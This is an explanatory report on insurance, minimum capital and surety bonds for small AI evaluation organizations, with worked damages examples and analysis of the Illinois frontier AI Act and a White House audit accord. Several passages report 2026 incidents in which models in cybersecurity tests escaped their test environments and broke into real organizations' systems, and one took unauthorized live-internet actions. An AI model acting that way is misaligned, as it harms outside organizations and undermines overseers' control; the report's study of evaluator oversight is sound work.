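# Professional indemnity insurance and capital requirements for small AI evaluation organizations

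## Small AI evaluators and the damages they could not pay

An AI evaluator is an outside organization that tests an AI model, or audits the developer that built it, and reports what it finds. Evaluators work mostly on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and look for dangers such as expert help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computer systems, or a tendency to escape the developer's control. The findings can help the developer decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and help customers, investors and governments judge how far to trust the developer's assurances.

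Careless testing by AI evaluators can cause other people large losses. In older professions, courts award damages for negligence, and the money to pay them comes most often from professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that negligent professional work caused a loss (Americans call it errors-and-omissions, or E&O, insurance). Minimum capital requirements, which make firms hold assets of their own above a set amount, also help ensure that damages can be paid. So do surety bonds, in which a third party promises to pay if the firm does not.

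People disagree about whether any of this suits AI evaluators. One camp would require evaluators to be able to pay for the harm their negligence causes. Another would shield them from liability, arguing that few would take on the work if a single mistake could ruin them. A third would insure the developer and set no financial requirements for evaluators. The camps disagree partly about facts: whether insurers would cover a missed catastrophe, whether bonds and compulsory insurance make firms more careful, whether underwriters (the people at an insurer who judge and price a risk) would improve how evaluators test, and whether small organizations could bear the cost.

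### The evaluators and their money

AI evaluators include both small specialist groups and much larger firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside audits of the leading developers, and its long list of contributors gives a fair picture of who does this work or hopes to. The list includes people from UL Solutions, a large, long-established product-safety company, and from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, research groups that grew up around AI safety and have no large business behind them.

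METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page of figures from the group's federal tax filings, shows income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million in 2024. At the end of that year METR had assets of $6.5 million and debts of $1.1 million, leaving net assets of $5.4 million. Its net assets equaled the year's surplus to the dollar, which suggests that METR entered 2024 with no reserve on its own books.

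Donors supplied 99.7 percent of METR's income that year. METR reported no program service revenue, the category for fees a nonprofit earns for its work, and so no testing fees from developers. About half of its spending, some $4.1 million, went to pay. The filing names eleven paid officers and senior staff, who each earned between about $142,000 and $244,000 from METR. At those rates, that total would cover perhaps two or three dozen people.

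These are healthy accounts for a young research nonprofit, but they would not go far in paying damages. At the 2024 rate of spending, $5.4 million would keep METR going for about eight months, and a court award would have to come out of the same money that pays salaries. Donors may also have restricted some of a nonprofit's net assets to particular projects. A commercial tester that buys insurance can add the premium to its fee, but METR relied on donations in 2024 and would have had to ask its donors for the money.

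Other evaluators do charge developers. Brundage and colleagues worry about this arrangement and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Those reforms would change where an evaluator's income comes from but would not by themselves give it a financial reserve.

The illustrative evaluator used below is an invented organization with a yearly income of $5 million and net assets of $3 million, round numbers that make the sums easier to follow. Compared with METR's 2024 figures, its income is a little over a third as large and its net assets are a little over half as large.

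### Four ways a test can cause loss

The loss that worries people most comes from a missed danger. An evaluator might test a model for the ability to help someone make a pathogen and find little, and the developer might then release the model, which later gives someone that help. The evaluator may have been negligent, perhaps by testing an early, weaker version or giving up after too few attempts. But a competent evaluator could also miss the danger, because a model's abilities are hard to draw out. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer alters the model or the software around it. The harm could be enormous, but a claim against the evaluator would be hard to win. Someone who sued would have to prove that the evaluator fell short of reasonable care and that a better test would have changed the developer's decision.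 The victims would also usually have no contract with the evaluator, which makes it harder to establish that the evaluator owed them a duty of care.

An evaluator can also raise a false alarm, reporting a danger that does not exist and leading the developer to hold back a release. The loss then falls on the developer, which is often the evaluator's own client, and it grows quickly. Suppose a developer has revenue of $500 million a year and the delayed model would have added a tenth to that. Each month of delay then costs about $4.2 million in sales, more than the illustrative evaluator's total assets. A contract between the two can cap or exclude such a claim, and a prudent evaluator would insist on that.

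Without a cap, an evaluator has more to fear from a false alarm than from a missed danger. A developer that has lost sales is easy to identify, has lawyers, and can point to a contract, while the future victims of a missed danger have none of these advantages. An evaluator that thinks only about who might sue it therefore has some reason to lean toward reassuring results, which undermines the safety test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, touches on the same pressure. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she has an interest in the subject, but her point holds regardless. When a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow its scope, the evaluator has to be able to stand behind the evidence, which is harder when it has only enough money to operate for eight months.

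Testing can also do damage directly, as it did in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and had then gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the cases in July. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a misconfiguration inside the third party's environment. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and according to the assessment Anthropic published in September, their instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

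Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, puts Anthropic's total at four cases by the end of September and notes that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

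Of all the losses an evaluator might cause, this is probably the easiest to bring to court. The victims know who they are, the damage is recent, and a judge can understand a faulty network setting without knowing machine learning. Responsibility may still be shared between the developer, whose model intruded, and whoever ran the test environment. The amounts might be modest for the AI industry but serious for a small group. If three organizations each spent $500,000 on investigation and repairs, the total of $1.5 million would equal half of the illustrative evaluator's net assets. A small evaluator would have to pay its lawyers even if it won the case, and unlike the UK institute, it would have no government behind it.

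The remaining danger is leaks, and the risk grows with the quality of the work because good testing requires seeing secrets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, and staff. METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents, which runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, already goes a long way toward this. Its investigators may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees who have permission to share confidential information.

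A stolen laptop or a careless email could give a rival a developer's confidential information, which may be worth far more than the evaluator. The developer would be the obvious claimant, but a leak could also harm outsiders. An evaluator that tests whether a model helps with weapons holds a record of the questions that get it to help, and a criminal would want that record.

### Judgment-proof

Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Many small businesses are judgment-proof against some conceivable accident, but AI evaluators exist to prevent much larger accidents.

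The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that California and New York use the same definition. The definition sets no upper limit on the damage.

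| | METR in 2024 | Illustrative evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $13.6 million | $5 million |
| Net assets | $5.4 million | $3 million |
| $1 billion as a multiple of net assets | 185 | 333 |
| Years of income needed to pay $1 billion | 73 | 200 |
| Share of a $1 billion loss that would use up net assets | 0.54% | 0.3% |

Even a small share of such a loss would be more than the illustrative evaluator could pay. A court would be unlikely to charge it with the whole loss, since the developer built and released the model, somebody may have misused it on purpose, and the evaluator only failed to warn of the danger. But at 1 percent of a $1 billion loss, the evaluator would owe $10 million, more than three times the $3 million it has. The same problem arises under the injury half of the definition. If a court awarded $2 million for each of 51 deaths, damages would total $102 million,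 and a 3 percent share would be $3.06 million, which also exceeds what the evaluator has.

Victims might also collect from the developer, and where the law lets them recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, they would go after the richest. This reduces the concern about evaluators but doesn't remove it. The largest developers could probably pay a billion dollars in damages, but a company that only just meets the Illinois definition of a large frontier developer, with yearly revenue a little above $500 million, might not be able to. If the evaluator couldn't pay either, victims would not be fully compensated.

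A second problem remains even if the developer pays every victim in full. An evaluator with $3 million can lose no more than that, whether its mistake does $3 million of harm or $3 billion, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to be careful once the potential harm exceeds $3 million. Economists have worked out this argument in formal models of how much care a firm will take. Evaluators also have other reasons to be careful. Many of their staff chose the job because they fear these harms, and a group known for missing a disaster would soon lose its donors and clients. The rival camps disagree about how far these motives can be relied on.

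### The audits that are coming

Until recently most of this could stay theoretical, because developers decided whether to let outside evaluators in. Brundage and colleagues write that developers did so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders therefore know little about how many of those contracts cap an evaluator's liability or require it to carry insurance. Two American schemes are about to make outside scrutiny routine.

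The first is the Illinois Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety-framework section. No other US state had required this. The auditor checks the developer's conduct against the Act and the developer's own published safety framework, which is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Investors, customers and the public could then rely on the signed report, and anyone who lost money by doing so would know who signed it.

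Section 10(d) requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality.

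The section does not require the auditor to carry insurance, hold capital or post a bond, and it does not protect the auditor from lawsuits. A second law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, lists the same conditions of competence and independence and no financial ones. It describes civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these are for developers' failures, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them. The Act creates no private right of action, so a person harmed after a bad audit would have to sue under ordinary negligence law.

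The second scheme takes effect sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. In December the companies agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards for safety controls are to follow by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

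None of the accord's four layers requires the auditor to carry insurance, hold capital or post a bond. The accord is fewer than 400 words long and has no mechanism for holding even the developers liable for a breach, according to the AFP report in New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a global assurance firm or a nonprofit with $3 million.

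Any financial requirement added now would apply to a field with few candidates. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois Act's conditions on competence and independence to shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the institutional independence the Act requires. Demand could grow faster than the pool. AFP reports that more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called in a September accord for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models, though the United States, the UK, China, Russia and France did not sign. The accord's last paragraph also leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law.

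The Illinois Act bans any "financial interest" between auditor and developer, which would presumably stop a developer from buying shares in a small auditor to build up the auditor's capital. It is less clear whether the ban would also stop the developer from promising to cover the auditor's losses or paying for its insurance, because the Act's definitions do not include the phrase.

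## How indemnity insurance, minimum capital and bonds work

An evaluator that buys professional indemnity insurance will usually start from a standard policy written for consultants or technology firms. Published examples include two American policies, Hiscox's *Professional Liability* (2013) and Tokio Marine HCC's *Miscellaneous Professional Liability* (2017), and a British one for technology companies in Hiscox's *Professional insurance portfolio* (2025). An evaluator with a good broker might negotiate changes to any of them. Insurers make changes too, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through American errors and omissions (E&O) policies.

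### What the insurer promises

A policy covers only the services it lists. Hiscox's American specimen policy covers the services listed in an attachment, and only if the insured performs them for others "for a fee or other compensation." That could be a problem for an evaluator funded by donations, as METR was in 2024. If the evaluator tested a model free of charge and missed something, an insurer with this wording could argue that nobody had paid for the work. A grant might count as other compensation, but that is open to dispute. Tokio Marine HCC avoids the problem by covering work done "for a fee or pro bono." The description of the services also matters, because an evaluator listed as a software consultant may have trouble claiming for a report on biological weapons.

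The insurer pays for mistakes, which Hiscox defines to include "any actual or alleged breach of duty, negligent act, error, omission." Tokio Marine HCC's definition is similar. Because an allegation is enough, both insurers must defend the evaluator against a covered claim even if it is groundless. This may be the most useful part of the policy after a missed danger, since a competent evaluator could spend a million dollars on lawyers to win a lawsuit. The victims would then get nothing from the insurer, however large their losses, because it pays only what the evaluator legally owes.

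The insurer also chooses the lawyers and can press the evaluator to settle. Suppose a developer sues over a false alarm and the insurer could settle for $1 million, but the evaluator refuses because it believes its finding was right. A court then awards $3 million. Under its American wording, Hiscox would pay no more than the $1 million plus the defense costs up to the refusal, leaving the evaluator to pay at least $2 million of the award. Tokio Marine HCC would also pay half of the further damages and costs, leaving the evaluator to pay $1 million of the award.

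An evaluator can face legal bills before anyone sues it. People who sue a developer will want the evaluator's test records, and Tokio Marine HCC pays up to $30,000 toward the cost of answering a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

### Limits, retention and dates

Most policies have one limit for each claim and another, called the aggregate limit, for all claims in a policy year. Insurers treat related mistakes as a single claim. Tokio Marine HCC counts mistakes as related if they have any fact, event or cause in common. If an evaluator ran the same flawed test on models from four developers, the resulting claims would probably all share one limit. The rule can also help the evaluator. If one faulty network setting let a model into three companies' systems, the evaluator would pay one retention instead of three.

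The insurer pays only after the evaluator has paid the retention (also called a deductible or, in Britain, an excess). In both American policies, defense costs then come out of the same limit as damages, so whatever the insurer spends on lawyers reduces the amount left for victims. This is common, and Beazley's *A&E Professional Liability/MediaTech* (2022), another American policy, opens with a notice that defense costs "will reduce and may exhaust the limit of liability."

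All these policies are claims-made, which means that the policy in force when the victim makes a claim is the one that pays. If an evaluator makes a mistake in a test in March 2027 and the victims sue in 2030, the claim falls under the 2030 policy, not the 2027 one. The 2030 policy will pay if its retroactive date, the earliest date of a mistake that the insurer will cover, is no later than March 2027. An evaluator that changes insurers in 2029 and accepts a new retroactive date loses its cover for all tests it did before that date.

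An evaluator that discovers its own mistake can report it to its insurer before anyone complains, and the insurer then treats a later claim over that mistake as if it had been made on the day of the report. If the evaluator keeps quiet and moves to another insurer, the new one can refuse the claim because the evaluator already knew of the problem. Insurers also forbid policyholders to admit liability without their consent. An evaluator that finds a serious error in a published safety report ought to correct it publicly and quickly, but would be wise to call its insurer first.

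Claims can also arrive after an evaluator has closed and its policy has ended. Run-off cover, which the American policies call an extended reporting period, insures against these claims. Hiscox sells three years of it for up to twice the last annual premium. Tokio Marine HCC offers up to six years for up to two and a half times the premium, so an evaluator that had been paying $20,000 a year might owe $50,000. The evaluator has 30 days to buy the cover, usually when it has little money, and gets only what remains of the old policy's limit. Harm that appears ten years after the test would be uninsured.

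### The ordinary exclusions

Many professional indemnity policies exclude deaths and physical destruction, the worst consequences of a missed danger. Hiscox's American policy excludes any claim arising out of bodily injury or damage to tangible property, and does not pay to defend one. This exclusion applies to nearly everything in the Illinois Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. Tokio Marine HCC has a similar exclusion but lifts it for professional services if the injury was "not directly caused by an Insured." An evaluator that failed to notice a model's skill with pathogens would have a good argument that somebody else directly caused the deaths. It could therefore receive the full limit under the Tokio Marine HCC policy for a disaster that paid nothing under Hiscox's.

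Other exclusions, which predate concerns about AI, would also apply to claims involving the weapons that evaluators test for. Tokio Marine HCC excludes nuclear events, whatever their cause, and the release of harmful chemicals. In Britain, Hiscox excludes claims connected with communicable disease or terrorism, and if the terrorism exclusion is disputed, the insured has to prove that it does not apply.

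Insurers also exclude fraud. An evaluator that knowingly signed a false report would have no cover, so the people it misled could not collect from the insurer. Hiscox's American policy excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged fraud, dishonesty, criminal conduct," without specifying that the conduct must be the insured's. A danger that an evaluator misses will often cause harm through a stranger's crime, and an insurer might then try to use the clause. The evaluator could reply that the clause must mean its own misconduct, because it also requires the insured to repay its defense costs once a court has established the wrongdoing. Tokio Marine HCC avoids this dispute by limiting its exclusion to the conduct of the insured and people for whom it is legally responsible.

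These policies fit a false alarm much better. They are designed for clients who lose money because of a consultant's negligent report, and both Hiscox policies also cover disparagement of someone's products, which would help if the evaluator had published its finding. The main difficulty is the evaluator's contract, because in the United States Hiscox and Tokio Marine HCC do not cover obligations that exist only because the insured agreed to them. If an evaluator promised a developer $1 million for every month of wrongful delay, or agreed to cover whatever third parties won in claims against the developer, it would have to pay out of its own assets. In Britain, Hiscox does cover sums agreed in advance if they were a fair estimate of the loss.

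Hiscox's British policy defines a hacker as "any artificial intelligence, entity or person" that gains or seeks unauthorized access to computers or data. A model that leaves its test environment and enters a company's systems is therefore a hacker. The policy excludes claims arising from hackers, except for some claims by clients, and that exception would not help outsiders like the three organizations in Anthropic's 2026 cases. The policy also excludes negligent errors in running computers, which would include a misconfigured test environment, again with exceptions for clients.

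Tokio Marine HCC pays at most $25,000 a year for security breaches, which include spreading malicious code and exposing personal data. If three victims had combined repair bills of $1.5 million, this would cover less than 2 percent. The 2013 Hiscox policy excludes failures to protect personal information but not cyberattacks in general. An insurer writing a new policy now would probably exclude more.

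None of the three policies is a good fit for a leak of the developer's secrets. Tokio Marine HCC excludes the misuse of proprietary information. The older Hiscox policy excludes theft of trade secrets, so it probably would not cover a leak from a stolen laptop but might cover one from a careless email. Hiscox's current British policy covers breach of confidence but excludes any disclosure of a trade secret, and an AI developer would normally regard its training methods as trade secrets. Hiscox's *Summary of change* (2025), a notice for renewing customers, lists this exclusion as a reduction from the previous policy, which covered trade-secret claims.

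### One claim for $20 million

The illustrative evaluator, with net assets of $3 million, buys a policy with a $100,000 retention and a $5 million limit that includes defense costs. After testing a model that can operate a company's bank accounts, it negligently reports that the model stays within its instructions. Once released, the model sends money from several hundred small businesses to the wrong places. The businesses sue the evaluator and win $20 million, and the defense costs $1.5 million. The loss is purely financial and involves no criminal, so we assume that no exclusion applies.

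The evaluator pays the first $100,000 of the legal bills and the insurer pays the other $1.4 million. The remaining $3.6 million of the policy limit goes to the victims. The evaluator hands over its remaining $2.9 million and closes. The victims receive $6.5 million, or about a third of what the court awarded, and probably a little less after the cost of winding up the evaluator. Without insurance, the evaluator would have spent $1.5 million of its $3 million on lawyers and left the victims $1.5 million, or 7.5 percent of the award.

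Covering defense costs on top of the limit would help less than one might expect. Hiscox sells such policies in Britain, but if the award exceeds the limit, Hiscox pays only a proportionate share of the defense costs. With a $5 million limit and a $20 million award, the insurer would pay a quarter of the legal bills left after the retention, or $350,000, and the evaluator would pay the other $1.05 million. The victims would get $5 million from the insurer and the evaluator's remaining $1.85 million, or $6.85 million in total.

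The difference matters more for an award below the limit. If the businesses had won $4 million, the evaluator would have had to pay $400,000 plus its retention under the first policy. If the policy had covered defense costs on top of the limit, the evaluator would have paid only its retention.

### Minimum capital

British rules for small investment advisers are a useful model because they combine a minimum capital requirement with compulsory insurance. The rules are in *IPRU-INV 13 Financial Resources Requirements for Personal Investment Firms*, a chapter of the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK.

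An adviser must always have capital of at least £20,000 or a percentage of its annual income, whichever is higher. The percentage is 5% or 10%, depending on the type of firm. A firm that offers a service called targeted support needs at least £500,000. An adviser with income of £5 million would usually need £250,000 or £500,000. It must also have indemnity insurance of at least £650,000 for a single claim and £1 million for the year.

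If a firm's policy excludes some of its past or present business, the firm must hold extra capital, and it must hold more again if its retention is above £5,000. For an adviser with £5 million of income, the minimum extra is £67,000 for an exclusion and £169,000 for a £100,000 retention. Adding these to £500,000 gives £736,000. The FCA tells firms to hold more if the minimum is too little for their circumstances. This would be very important for an evaluator, since £67,000 would not replace cover against a missed catastrophe. FCA guidance also treats it as unreasonable for defense costs to reduce the cover available for a claim, as they do in both American policies.

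Capital is roughly a firm's assets minus its debts, adjusted for assets that would be hard to use in a crisis. The FCA expects the extra capital to be in assets the firm could turn into cash within 90 days. An evaluator's money in the bank would qualify, but specialized equipment might not. A regulator would have to decide how to treat a grant that the donor had restricted to one project.

Advisers calculate their capital from the accounts they report to the FCA. They must also tell the FCA immediately if their insurer cancels their policy, if claims use up the annual limit, or if they cannot find cover within 28 days of needing it. *IFPR own funds and liquid assets*, by the accountancy firm MAH, describes a separate regime for larger investment firms. Under this regime, a firm must warn the FCA when its capital falls below 110 percent of the requirement, and must wind down if it falls below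 a further threshold. A firm with a $500,000 requirement would have to give the warning when its capital fell below $550,000. Some smaller firms lost the option of relying on indemnity insurance instead of capital under this regime.

In the $20 million claim, a minimum capital requirement of $500,000 would not help the victims. The illustrative evaluator already has $3 million, so without insurance they would still get $1.5 million. A $5 million minimum would increase that to $3.5 million, but only if the evaluator could raise the other $2 million. The capital is also not set aside for victims. The firm can lose it in a bad year, and in an insolvency the victims usually share what is left with other creditors.

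### Surety bonds

A surety bond involves three parties. The principal, in this case the evaluator, has an obligation to meet. The obligee is whoever the bond protects, which might be a client or a state agency acting for the public. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the obligee up to a fixed amount if the principal fails to meet its obligation. What counts as a failure depends on the bond's wording, so a bond meant for victims of negligent testing would have to cover the evaluator's failure to pay a court judgment.

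The main difference from insurance is that the surety can then recover what it paid from the principal. Sureties generally require the principal to sign an agreement to repay them, and owners of small companies often have to sign personally. A nonprofit has no owners to sign, so a surety would probably want collateral such as cash or a bank letter of credit.

Collateral can undo most of a bond's benefit. Suppose the illustrative evaluator has no insurance but has deposited $1 million in cash with a surety to get a $1 million bond. It loses the $20 million case and spends $1.5 million on lawyers. The surety pays the victims $1 million and keeps the deposit, and the evaluator has $500,000 left to give them. The victims get $1.5 million, the same as they would have received without the bond. The bond still keeps the $1 million from going to the evaluator's lawyers and other creditors.

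Without collateral, the surety takes a real risk. It pays the victims $1 million and then claims that sum back from the evaluator. The evaluator has only $1.5 million left, and the victims are still owed $19 million. If the surety and the victims share the $1.5 million in proportion to what each is owed, the victims get about $1.43 million more, for a total of about $2.4 million, and the surety recovers only $75,000. Few sureties would knowingly accept those terms from a small evaluator.

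British rules let an adviser replace indemnity insurance with a comparable guarantee, similar to a bond, from a bank, building society or insurer. The FCA defines this as an enforceable written agreement on terms at least equal to those of the insurance the adviser would otherwise need.

### What each costs and leaves behind

| | Insurance with a $5 million limit | Minimum capital of $500,000 | Surety bond of $1 million |
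|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Insurer up to the limit, after the retention | Evaluator | Evaluator, and the surety for what it cannot recover |
| Who monitors | Insurer, mostly at application and renewal | Regulator, through the firm's reports | Surety, mostly before issuing the bond |
| After insolvency | Policy still pays if it covers the date of the claim | Creditors share whatever is left | Bond still pays, up to its amount |
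| Victims' share of $20 million | $6.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million to $2.4 million |
| Yearly cost | Premium | Lost use of the money | Fee, plus lost use of any collateral |

If an evaluator becomes insolvent, its insurance protects claimants better than its own money does, but the protection has gaps. Hiscox promises in its American policy that "Your bankruptcy or insolvency shall not relieve Us of any of Our obligations," and Tokio Marine HCC lets people who have won a judgment collect under the policy. However, both insurers can withhold payment until the evaluator pays the retention, which it may be unable to do if it is bankrupt. Both can also refuse to pay if the evaluator gave seriously misleading answers when it applied for cover, so victims may lose compensation because the evaluator was dishonest. The FCA prohibits advisers' policies from limiting cover because the adviser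 has become insolvent, and a rule for evaluators could do the same.

The published prices are for much smaller and more ordinary businesses. Insureon's *Information Technology Business Insurance*, a broker's price guide from May 2026, gives a median of $110 a month ($1,320 a year) for technology firms' E&O cover, with premiums ranging from about $500 to more than $9,000 a year. The typical policy has a $1 million limit and a $2,500 retention, and most of these customers have fewer than five employees. Progressive Commercial's *How much does professional liability insurance cost?* reports a median of $50 a month for its new customers across professions in 2025. An evaluator with $5 million of income and a role in decisions about dangerous models should expect to pay far more.

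Insurers regularly sell technology companies $5 million limits. Insureon finds that 11 percent of its technology customers choose one, and Tokio Marine HCC's *Cyber and Technology E&O Appetite* (2025) lists $5 million as a first layer of cover and up to $10 million on top of another policy. The price of either for an AI evaluator would depend on how an underwriter judged work with almost no claims history.

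Sureties usually charge a percentage of the bond amount. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 3 percent a year for firms with good credit, or $10,000 to $30,000 on a $1 million bond, and more for weaker firms. Insureon's quote of $117 a month is for a different kind of bond, a fidelity bond, which repays clients when a firm's employee steals from them.

An evaluator pays no premium on capital it holds in reserve, and the money can earn interest. But a $500,000 reserve is a tenth of the illustrative evaluator's yearly income, and would employ two or three senior staff for a year at METR's 2024 pay.

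## The case for requiring evaluators to be able to pay

Insurance, capital and bonds all cost an evaluator money, so anyone who wants to make them compulsory must show that somebody else gains. The most obvious candidates are the businesses that a faulty evaluation misleads. When the illustrative evaluator lost a $20 million case, these businesses collected $6.5 million if it had a $5 million policy and $1.5 million if it had only its own assets.

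An evaluator's ability to pay matters most when the company that made the product can't. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants containing industrial-grade silicone. The company shut down in 2010 and its founder received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, according to Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). Women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified the implants as meeting safety rules. In February 2021 a French appeals court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports more than 13,000 plaintiffs, for a total of at least €39 million, or about $47 million at the time. The illustrative evaluator's $3 million, shared among the same women, would have come to about $230 each.

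Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that victims can be compensated in other ways. People can insure themselves against being harmed by someone who cannot pay, as many American drivers do, and governments can set up public funds. But hardly anyone would think to insure against a missed danger in an AI model, and a public fund would make taxpayers pay for evaluators' mistakes. Neither approach would give evaluators a reason to test more carefully.

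### What an evaluator stands to lose

Shavell's paper is mainly about how having to pay for harm gives a firm a reason to be careful. In its model, a firm spends x on preventing an accident that would cause harm h. The chance of the accident, p(x), falls as spending rises. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes minimizes the same sum, so it chooses the same level of care. But a firm with assets w, where w is less than h, can lose at most w, so it minimizes x + p(x)w instead and spends too little on care.

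How far the firm underspends on care depends on the ratio of h to w. The socially optimal level of spending is where the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)h = 1. The firm stops where −p′(x)w = 1. If it has $3 million (w) and could cause $100 million of harm (h), it stops when its last dollar still prevents about $33 of expected harm to other people.

Suppose the illustrative evaluator is testing a model with a hidden danger that could do $100 million of damage. Its basic tests leave a 2 percent chance that it misses the danger and the damage follows. Another $400,000 of testing would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, lowering the expected damage by $1.5 million (1.5 percent of $100 million), nearly four times the cost of the testing. But the evaluator has only $3 million to lose, so the extra testing would lower its own expected loss by only $45,000 (1.5 percent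 of $3 million) and leave it $355,000 worse off on average. The testing would pay for itself only if the evaluator had at least about $26.7 million at stake ($400,000 divided by 1.5 percent).

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the evaluator pays for any harm that follows from a miss, however careful it was. Victims would more likely have to prove negligence. If a court would treat the basic tests as negligent and the extra tests as reasonable care, doing the extra tests removes the evaluator's whole 2 percent risk of paying, and the break-even point falls to $20 million. Shavell finds more generally that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. The table gives the evaluator's expected cost, including the extra testing and any damages.

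| Evaluator's assets | Basic tests | Extra tests, strict liability | Extra tests, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $60,000 | $415,000 | $400,000 |
| $20 million | $400,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $26.7 million | $533,000 | $533,000 | $400,000 |
| $100 million | $2,000,000 | $900,000 | $400,000 |

Under either rule, an evaluator with $3 million saves money by doing the worse job. Its staff may well do the extra tests anyway because they care about the result. The model is more worrying when applied to commercial evaluators that compete on price. An evaluator that charges an extra $400,000 for the tests can lose the contract to one that skips them, and the developer may not be able to tell the two evaluations apart until something goes wrong.

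Having little to lose also affects which jobs a firm accepts. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million. An evaluator without a biologist on staff might agree to test whether a model can help with pathogens. If its testing carried the same 2 percent risk, the job would be worth taking for the firm at any profit above $60,000, even though the expected damage was $2 million.

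Shavell explains why sensible evaluators may not buy enough insurance unless a rule requires it. A firm with $30,000 that buys $100,000 of cover spends 70 percent of its premium insuring losses it would never have had to pay. For an evaluator with $3 million that wanted cover for a $20 million claim, the proportion would be 85 percent. Going without insurance can therefore be rational even for an organization that dislikes risk, and the people who bear the losses have no say in the decision.

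### Capital or insurance

A minimum capital requirement raises w directly. Insurance is more complicated because the insurer bears the loss. Suppose the evaluator has to buy cover for the full $100 million, at a price equal to the expected payout. If the insurer can see how thoroughly the evaluator tests, it will charge a premium of $2 million if the evaluator runs only the basic tests and at most $500,000 if it also runs the extra ones, so the evaluator will spend $400,000 on the extra tests to save at least $1.5 million. If the insurer cannot see this, it charges the same premium either way, and the extra tests bring the evaluator no financial benefit. Shavell proves the general result that compulsory full cover produces the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and none if they cannot.

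This is a serious qualification, but an uninsured evaluator with few assets has a version of the same problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a lack of assets as a source of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and writes mainly about developers, but the point also applies to evaluators. An evaluator that can't pay has something like free insurance from its future victims, who have no chance to ask questions first or refuse to cover it.

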